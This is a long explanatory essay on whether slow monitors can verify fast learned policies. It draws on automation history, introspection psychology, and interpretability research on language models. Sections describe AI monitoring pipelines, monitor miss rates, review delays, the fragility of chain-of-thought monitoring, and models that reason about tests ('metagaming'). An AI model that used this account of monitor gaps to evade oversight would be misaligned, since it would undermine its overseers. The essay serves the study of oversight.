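# Can a slower monitoring component verify a fast learned policy's operation?

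## What would it mean for a slow monitor to verify a fast policy?

In machine learning and control engineering, a policy is a function from a system's observations to its actions. Engineers write some policies by hand as explicit rules. A learned policy comes from training, on examples or by trial and error, which does not produce a list of the rules the policy follows. Many learned policies are also fast, meaning that they choose actions without explicit step-by-step deliberation. A monitor is a human or machine component, often slower than the policy, that examines the policy and can report, flag or stop what it does. To verify the policy is to establish a stated claim about it to a stated standard, which may be a mathematical proof or only a measured error rate.

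This description of a fast policy fits human intuition, as when an experienced driver brakes before she can say what she saw. It also fits a robot controller whose trained network reads camera images and joint angles and sends the motors many commands a second.

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the text so far, transforms it through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. The observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so a single forward pass is one step of a fast policy, even when the whole answer takes a minute to appear. The numbers the network computes during a forward pass are its activations. They change with every input,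 whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same.

### Three claims that can come apart

"The policy is working properly" can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another. Write π(o) for the action that policy π returns on observation o. A monitor might try to verify that:

- the action is acceptable: π(o) is among the actions that a competent judge would allow for this particular o;
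- the process was the intended one: the computation that led from o to π(o) relied on the considerations its designers meant it to rely on;
- the policy will stay within limits on unseen inputs: π(o) is acceptable for every o in some stated range, or at least with probability 1 − ε when o comes from some stated distribution.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier to approve or refuse loans and wants its decisions to be based on income and debt. In the bank's old records, people who gave a landline number repaid more often than people who gave only a mobile number, because settled households tended to have landlines. The classifier therefore learned to rely mostly on whether an applicant gave a landline number. A woman with a good salary, no debts and a landline applies. The classifier approves her and she repays. A loan officer who reviewed her file would rightly agree with the approval.

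Yet the process was wrong, since the policy would have refused the same woman if she had no landline. The policy will not stay within limits either. As households give up their landlines, it will refuse more financially sound applicants and keep approving people deep in debt who still have landlines. Reading more files from the same years would help the officer less than he might hope, because in most of them the landline and the good finances go together. Resubmitting the woman's file with the landline box empty would expose the fault, but he would have to suspect the landline's role first.

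A policy can also stay within limits for a bad reason, as the classifier would if landlines and repayment stayed correlated forever. Conversely, a policy that weighs exactly the intended considerations will still return a bad action when someone mistypes the salary.

Testing alone cannot settle the claim about unseen inputs when the range of inputs is open-ended. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put its language models in every possible environment, so it relies on evaluations and observations in narrower settings. How well those results carry over is partly an empirical question. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is meant to check, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might have expected the opposite. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better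 in production, so the tests had some predictive value.

### Wiener's checkers programs and Bainbridge's control room

The problem is much older than today's networks. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised it in a lecture in December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version the following May. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took the game-playing programs of the time as his example. The simplest kind gave each legal play a score, a weighted sum along the lines of

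score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the pieces),

and made the play with the highest score. A learning program also stopped from time to time to go back over the record of past games and work out which weights went best with winning. At checkers, after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. It was, in present terms, a small learned policy.

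Wiener worried that people would respond to a machine too slowly. A machine may be open to human criticism in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant"; by the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. He also worried that people would not understand the machine well enough. With this kind of programming, designers lack an effective grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, so they may have a switch within reach but lack the information to decide when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

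Norbert Wiener accepted that people may always come to understand the elements of a machine's behaviour eventually, but that understanding could come after the damage was done. So if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interfere, he wrote, its makers had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Following that advice means establishing in advance how the machine will behave, instead of watching its actions, and this is the kind of claim that testing is least able to settle.

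*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants and flight decks, where automatic equipment is in control and a person monitors it. Bainbridge argues that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it more quickly than a person, taking more dimensions into account and using more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge, at some higher level, whether its decisions look acceptable. Her argument rules out verifying the process, at least while the machine is running, but still allows a check on the action.

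Bainbridge then doubted even that much. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, an operator who disagrees with the computer has no good reason to prefer his own view, so she concluded that he has "an impossible task". Her conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, since some answers are far easier to check than to find, but it holds where the monitor would have to solve the original problem again to judge the solution.

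Bainbridge also noted that, in vigilance studies, even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Having the operator keep a log would not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought that if a person had to follow the details, the computer would have to make decisions by methods, and at a rate, that the person could follow, even where this was technically less efficient.

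Two of Bainbridge's assumptions no longer always hold. She assumed that the computer had written rules, so someone with enough time could check its behaviour against them, but a learned policy has no such rules. She also assumed that the monitor was a person. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it is now typical to have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. A machine monitor does not get bored, so the half-hour limit does not apply to it, but Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm system is not working properly still does.

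### Fast and slow thinking in one head

AI researchers often borrow terms from dual-process theory, which psychologists use to describe quick and slow judgement. In the version Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, System 1 is quick, intuitive and often unconscious, while System 2 is slow and deliberate and handles harder problems. A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone new to the puzzle first thinks of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. We can check the first answer this way without knowing how it came to mind, because the puzzle provides a clear test of whether an answer is right.

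The names System 1 and System 2 suggest two separate parts of the mind, one supervising the other. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains why researchers have moved away from that view. Keith Stanovich, who coined the names, now prefers the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. He and his colleague Evans define Type 2 as processing that uses working memory to reason about hypothetical cases, and Type 1 as everything else. The other traits people associate with each type do not reliably occur together. For example, a skilled typist does not need to consciously monitor her fingers, but she types only when she intends to.

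The essay also argues that slow reasoning consists largely of fast steps. To multiply 17 by 24, a person produces 10 × 24 = 240 more or less automatically, holds the result in mind and goes on to the next step. If this is right, people check their intuitions with the help of other intuitions, and faults in those can pass into the check. Evans points out that slow reasoning can also go wrong because people apply the wrong rule or make mistakes in applying the right one.

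Engineers can still build the two-part arrangement. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a design with a fast solver that draws on past experience, a slow solver that usually reasons by rules, and a separate module that decides whether to accept the fast answer. The module bases this decision on the proposed solution and the fast solver's confidence and past record. In the basic design, it accepts the fast answer when no time remains to run the slow solver. In a test on navigating grids, the combination took less than half the slow solver's average time and incurred lower average penalties than either solver alone, though results varied widely between runs. For planning problems, the module simulates the fast solver's plan and calculates what share of the goals it meets, but it does not examine how the fast solver arrived at the plan.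 The module automates the task Bainbridge left to the operator, judging whether the output is acceptable.

A language model lacks even this separation. Many current models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The same network, with the same weights, produces both the quick answer and the written deliberation, at one forward pass per token. During deliberation, each pass takes in the text that earlier passes wrote, so the text serves as a kind of working memory, much as the 240 did in the multiplication. The deliberation is therefore the fast process run many times, not a separate slow supervisor, and a systematic fault in the network may affect both the answer and the reasoning. The text also records little of the computation, because each pass computes a large number of activations but outputs only one token.

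The chain-of-thought text is still useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and elsewhere, recommends investing in monitoring chains of thought for an intent to misbehave, alongside existing safety methods. Its abstract acknowledges that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

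### Evidence, access and time

A monitor can draw on actions, self-reports, activations and logs. Actions are what the policy does, such as approving a loan, deleting a file or sending a command to a motor. Self-reports are what a system says about its own states, reasons or past actions. A chain of thought can be treated as a self-report for most purposes, although the model also uses it to carry out the task. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally during a forward pass. Logs are records kept for later review, and they may include any of the other three. How much of this evidence exists depends on the policy.

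| | Actions | Self-reports | Activations | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intuition | Visible behaviour | Yes, of uncertain accuracy | No comparable readout | Only if someone keeps them |
| Forward pass of a language model | The next token | Yes, through further passes | Complete, for whoever runs the model | Easy to keep |
| Robot controller | Motor commands | Usually none | Complete, for whoever runs the controller | Easy to keep, quick to pile up |

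UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, uses a different division: activations, chain of thought, external actions and messages between AI systems.

Limited access is the first obstacle to verification. Experiments on introspection cast doubt on people's access to their own intuitions. Whoever runs a neural network can record every activation, but that is far from knowing what the activations represent, and outsiders often can't get the recordings at all. Institutional rules can restrict access further. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process full chains of thought, and that the institute considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result.

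Even a monitor with complete access may be too slow. A robot controller will have sent many more commands before a person finishes reviewing one, and how much delay is acceptable depends on how quickly harm follows. The same problem occurs in slower work, such as coding. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI has a reasoning model review about 99.9 percent of its internal coding agents' traffic, about 30 minutes after the fact. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the risk score can arrive after colleagues have merged the code, so even a perfectly accurate review may come too late to prevent harm.

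UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which the available evidence lets people tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. This covers more than spotting bad actions, since "as intended" can also apply to the process behind them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from pre-release tests of advanced models that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some of them faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

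### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Proofs about large learned policies are rare, so verification is usually judged by the monitor's two error rates. The false-negative rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Either rate means little without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has a false-negative rate of zero.

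Exame reports that, in a simulated security exercise, UK AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. With only the record of actions, the monitor missed 19 percent of the logs that contained a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51 percent. Neither the number of logs nor any explanation of why the monitor did worse is public, so the results show that more evidence can make a monitor worse, but not how often it does.

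When misconduct is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a policy takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor has a false-negative rate of 19 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It catches 81 of the bad actions but also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about one flag in 63 is genuine. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's human reviewers read roughly thirty summaries a week. At thirty flags a week, a team would need more than three years to review them all.

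Developers respond by running several monitors in sequence, starting with those that take the least compute. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes one such arrangement, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. It starts with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. OpenAI sets these to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent goes through the transcripts of whatever still looks suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag. Without a sample like this, it would have little idea what the probes miss, since false negatives are never flagged.

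Measuring any of these rates requires sorting the good cases from the bad. This is often feasible for actions, since a lender can see whether the borrower repaid. It is much harder for the process, because repayment doesn't show whether income or the landline box produced the approval. Researchers who want an error rate for claims about process therefore usually have to plant the cause themselves, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and then check whether the monitor detects it.

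## How much can people report about their own automatic thinking?

Psychologists have long tested whether people can report the causes of their own behavior. They change one detail of a situation, confirm that the change alters what people do, and then ask those people why they did it. The person being asked is both the fast policy and its monitor. If anyone has privileged access to a policy (information about its states that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks), it should be this person.

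### Identical stockings and a useless hint

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such experiments and added several of their own. In one, an interviewer who claimed to be running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have affected their choice when asked directly. Knit, sheerness and weave sound like good reasons for liking stockings, as Nisbett and Wilson point out, but they cannot explain a preference among identical pairs.

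People not only overlooked real causes but also reported causes that had no detectable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene, yet 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

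Even a correct report may be a lucky guess. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. Most said it had just dawned on them. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint.

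That third may not have had any insight into their own thinking. Maier also showed some people a different cue, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found did not help. Everyone who saw the useless cue before the real one credited the useless cue and denied that the real one had played any part.

### Comparing reports with outsiders' guesses

A researcher can separate insight from guesswork by asking people who never did the task what they think would have influenced them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how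 much each detail had influenced each judgement. Outsiders, who saw no file, answered questions such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

Because different readers got different details, Nisbett and Bellows could measure each detail's actual effect. The correlations below range from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no agreement) to −1 (perfect disagreement).

| Judgement | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
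|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had shaped their judgement of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true effects. On the other three qualities, readers were rarely right, and their mistakes closely matched the outsiders'.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour usually apply a theory about what tends to cause such behaviour. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties. Her answer will be right whenever the plausible cause is also the real one. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

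They acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also compared groups, so nobody can tell which individual denials were false. For example, about a quarter of shoppers would have chosen the right-most stockings even if position had no effect.

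### Swapped faces and redirected hands

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues devised a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

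Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. They noticed no more than 27 percent even with unlimited time to choose and two dissimilar faces. Including those who said afterwards that they had spotted something brings the total to at most 26 percent of all swaps.

Some of the explanations could not have been true. A participant might say she had chosen a woman for her dark hair when she had chosen the blonde. Other explanations described the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of him. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found explanations of swapped and real choices equally detailed, emotional and confident.

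Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the effect choice blindness and proposed using it to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. Gabriel Vogel's thesis on the subject provides better evidence, because people still missed false feedback when he told them to look for it.

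The choice blindness experiment shows that people can forget or fail to check which face they chose and still give a convincing explanation. It does not show that people also invent their reasons when nobody swaps the photographs. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility only as a radical reading of their results.

Movements are a purer case of a fast policy because people rarely deliberate about them. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor performance in normal subjects*, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw straight lines on a tablet. The apparatus hid the hand and showed only the line, which a computer could tilt by up to 10 degrees to the left or right. To keep the visible line straight, people had to steer the hand the other way. At 10 degrees, the hand would end a 20-centimetre stroke about 3.5 centimetres to one side.

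In Fourneret and Jeannerod's experiment, people successfully corrected their hand movements but, when asked which way the hand had gone, greatly underestimated how far it had strayed from the line they saw. Their motor systems had detected and corrected the error without their being accurately aware of the correction.

A mismatch in movement can also mislead people about the outcome. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people rejected the outcome they wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through an incorrect action. This is the reverse of choice blindness, in which people accept a result they should question.

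### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a less pessimistic conclusion from this kind of evidence. They argued that researchers often ask people for information that never entered their working memory, and that people can report much more reliably on what they currently have in mind. They therefore distinguished thinking aloud during a task from explaining one's thoughts.

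Someone multiplying 17 by 24 might say "240, 168, 408" as she works. Ericsson and Simon argue that speaking may slow her down but should not otherwise change how she does the calculation, because she already has those numbers in mind. If an experimenter asks why she split 17 into 10 and 7, she has to think about something the task did not require. A listener can check each number she says, but not how she retrieved it from memory.

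Putting thoughts into words can do harm. *Thinking about thinking* (Mega and Volz, 2014) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a detailed description of the robber were markedly worse at picking him out from photographs than those who did not. In another experiment, students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain courses made choices further from experts' opinions than other students did.

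The psychologist Jonathan Schooler and his colleagues, whose work Mega and Volz draw on, believe that such distortions can occur even when people think aloud. The robbery experiment suggests that asking for a running commentary on a visual judgement could make the judgement worse. It does not establish that thinking aloud distorts arithmetic, because describing a face means translating a visual memory into words, whereas someone doing a sum already has numbers to say.

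### Reporting the weights in a choice

People can sometimes report more than the thoughts passing through their minds. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether they know how much each consideration counts when they choose. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. In the standard model of such a choice, the value of option A is

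V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A),

where x₁(A) is the option's score on the first attribute and w₁ is the weight the person gives to it. This has the same form as the score in Wiener's checkers program. Other versions of the model allowed for shortcuts, such as choosing on one attribute alone.

The researchers fitted these models to each person's choices to estimate the weights, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Many participants, including about half of those choosing homes, had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

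Morris and colleagues also ran the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed each observer all the choices one participant had made and paid the observer for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The people who had made the choices still did better, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They were also more likely to identify which combination of shortcuts they had used, although only 35 to 47 percent got this completely right.

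These results surprised specialists. In a group of 147 decision scientists, the predicted average correlation for the weights in the home studies was 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues' results may differ from Nisbett and Bellows's for several reasons. Nisbett and Bellows compared average reports with average effects, so their study could not show whether an individual knew how her own weights differed from other people's. Morris and colleagues could estimate each person's weights separately. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and laid out every attribute in a table. An attribute's influence may be harder to notice in real life, where nobody lists the attributes.

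Describing one's own choices more accurately than an observer also does not prove direct introspection. A participant might know from past experience that she hates small homes and infer from that how much size affects her choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole advantage, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They suggest a better test, in which a subtle visual cue changes how people choose in a way they would not expect, and researchers see whether they can report the change.

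A skilled interviewer may also help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face-swapping experiment but guided participants in describing some of their choices. They report that participants detected the swap in 80 percent of cases with this help, and they cite a detection rate of about 20 percent for the original protocol.

They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can gain access through specific mental acts. The detection rate is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because describing a choice at length could help someone remember the face she chose. She could then notice a swap without knowing why she preferred that face. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes a more direct test of whether training people to attend to their thoughts works, which is to check whether their reported weights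 move closer to the weights estimated from their choices.

### Knowing how sure to be

People can judge how likely they are to be right without knowing how they reached an answer. This judgment is a form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. As Morris and colleagues note, people's confidence in a choice often tracks its quality. Someone whose "nearly certain" answers are right more often than her "not sure" answers can use her confidence to decide which answers to check, even if they all came to her automatically.

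In *Self-evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017), Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw compare ways the brain might produce such confidence. Suppose a person has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, with both equally likely. Let d = 1 for right and d = −1 for left. Her brain receives a signal x, equal to d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" otherwise.

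In a first-order model, her confidence comes from the same signal as her answer. The probability that she is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)).

A weak signal of 0.5 gives 73 percent confidence and a strong one of 1.5 gives 95 percent. Confidence can therefore track accuracy very well, but it can never fall below 50 percent, because the person always picks the answer the signal favours. Someone using only this signal could not conclude that she had probably just made a mistake.

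People often realise that they have pressed the wrong key as soon as they press it, even if it is too late to stop. A second-order model allows for this by giving the confidence judgement its own signal, related but not identical to the one behind the action. Suppose the two signals have independent noise, and a person answers "right" while her confidence signal is −1.5, which points left. Given both her answer and that signal, the probability that she was correct is about 21 percent. A model in which the brain keeps gathering evidence after the answer can also explain such reversals.

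A second signal helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. If both signals always contain the same noise, the second-order model gives the same confidence as the first-order one. A shared bias causes a similar problem. If stockings on the right seem better to a shopper both when she chooses and when she later judges her choice, the bias that led to the choice will also make her feel sure of it.

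### Mind-reading turned on oneself

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that self-knowledge is uneven because people work out their own judgements and decisions with the same mental faculty they use to interpret other people. On his view, they have access to perceptions, mental images and inner speech, the sort of material that global workspace theory describes as widely available within the mind. He thinks they have to interpret this material to find out what they have decided or why.

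Carruthers's theory explains choice blindness well. A participant holding a photograph that she apparently chose interprets the situation as an onlooker would, and looks for something attractive in the face. The theory can also explain the advantage over observers that Morris and colleagues found in people reporting on their own choices. Someone choosing a home may remember saying to herself that the kitchen was too small, which an observer never hears. She would then have evidence that the observer lacks, but no special way of interpreting it.

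The visual-cue test would be a harder test of Carruthers's view. If people could accurately report a change that left no trace in their behaviour, imagery or inner speech, their accuracy would be hard to explain by interpretation alone. If they could not, the result would favour his view, though some processes might still be open to introspection.

### What each kind of report can support

People's reports of what is in their minds are most useful when their thinking involves steps they are aware of. Someone doing a multiplication can report an intermediate result, such as 240, which someone else can check. Much automatic thinking has no such steps. People asked for their mother's maiden name usually recall it at once and, if asked how, can only say that it came to them.

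A person's confidence in an action can help indicate whether the action is acceptable. A loan officer who knows when he is unsure about a file can send it to a colleague, which may catch bad decisions without revealing what caused them. But he would not send the files on which a bias makes him confident.

Weights give more information about the decision process and can help predict new choices. If someone accurately reports that she cares far more about size than kitchen quality, a monitor can use that to anticipate which home she will pick next. But a list of weights covers only the considerations someone thought to include. A person who accurately reports her weights for nine attributes may still favour whichever option is on the right.

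Reports of causes need the most outside checking, since they tend to be wrong when the real cause seems implausible. An experimenter can change the suspected cause and see whether the choice changes, as Nisbett and Wilson did. They also expected explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and fill the gaps with what usually matters. A shopper who was already wrong about the effect of position when asked beside the stockings would therefore give a less accurate account a week later.

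## Which of a language model's internal representations can it put into words?

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is one explanation of why people can report only some of their mental processing. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, each fast and largely cut off from the others. A few pieces of information at a time enter a small shared store, the workspace, which all these processes can read. Some of these processes produce speech, so people can talk about whatever is in the workspace, while the rest of the processing stays automatic.

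In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a store like this in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, although nobody designs language models to have one. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They first identified the representations (patterns of activations that stand for something, such as a concept) that the model was disposed to put into words. Then they tested whether these representations had the other properties the theory gives to the workspace: changing on instruction, carrying the steps of silent reasoning, serving many different tasks, and staying out of routine processing.

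### The Jacobian lens

At each token position, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the final numbers translate directly into words. The logit lens applies W_U to the list at middle layers instead. It works less well at earlier layers, because later layers change how the network encodes information.

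The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the layers in between. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take its activations h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each of these numbers would alter each number in the final layer, at position t and at every later position t′. This table of rates of change is a Jacobian matrix, ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t).
3. Average these matrices over all the positions and about a thousand prompts of ordinary text, to get one matrix for the layer: J_ℓ = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t.
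4. To read a new activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last steps: lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add to 1. Sorting the shares ranks the words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging in step 3 separates what a representation means from its effect in any one prompt. Suppose an activation represents a spider. Strengthening it might make the model more likely to say "eight" in a prompt about legs and "silk" in a prompt about webs. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts largely cancels such effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider" where the word would fit. A rival method, trained to predict the model's output from each layer, predicts the next token better than the J-lens, but it tends to show the answer and miss the concepts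 the model used to reach it.

### Defining J-space

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, v. There are more tokens than numbers in the residual stream, so with enough of these vectors one could build almost any activation, and "can be put into words" would exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. J-space is the set of activations of the form

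h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where no a is negative and at most k of them are above zero. They usually set k at 25 or less, and acknowledge that the exact choice is somewhat arbitrary. The point in J-space nearest to a given activation is its J-space component. This component never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model computes lies in the remainder.

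### Swapping one concept for another

The J-lens picks out representations by their effect on words, so some connection with what the model says is guaranteed. To find out whether J-space does more than this, the researchers edited it. They measured how strongly an activation pointed along the vectors for two concepts, s and t, and exchanged the two amounts, c_s and c_t:

h_new = h + (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t.

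So an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and nothing else changes.

In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced it with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. In another experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which requires it to work out the animal first. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tested 50 such two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

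Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer, rather than that the "spider" vector simply has a little "8" mixed into it.

These results leave open whether the part of a representation outside the J-space could have the same effects. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involved the concept. They split each representation into a J-space component, which held roughly 6 to 15 percent of the variation, and the remainder, then swapped each part separately.

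| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the remainder's modest effect came mostly from later layers writing the concept back into J-space. This is the strongest evidence that J-space has a special role, because it compares two representations of the same concept.

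The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that one swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full experiment covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked best for countries (42 of 48 trials) and never worked for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had barely detected the original concept. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space or represent them in a way the lens misses.

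### Changing J-space on instruction

Gurnee and colleagues tested for something like deliberate control by telling Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in the readout in several layers, though the model wrote nothing about fruit. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers.

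Much of this effect may come from the mention of the concept rather than from control, since just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept also made little difference. But telling it that the concept was irrelevant reduced the concept's presence to well below the level that a mention produced, so instructions have some influence.

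A further experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. Across this and three similar tasks, the instruction typically raised the imagined property in the J-lens readout by several standard deviations. It moved a probe for the same property in the remaining activations by no more than about one standard deviation, whereas real examples, such as Python code, moved the probe by three to six. The instruction therefore changed J-space but had almost no effect on the model's underlying reading of the text.

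### What works without J-space

The researchers also gave the model Spanish passages without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still identify a French sentence inserted in the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

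"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, including those where changing it had no effect. A monitor therefore can't infer from a word's presence in J-space that the model is using it for the task at hand.

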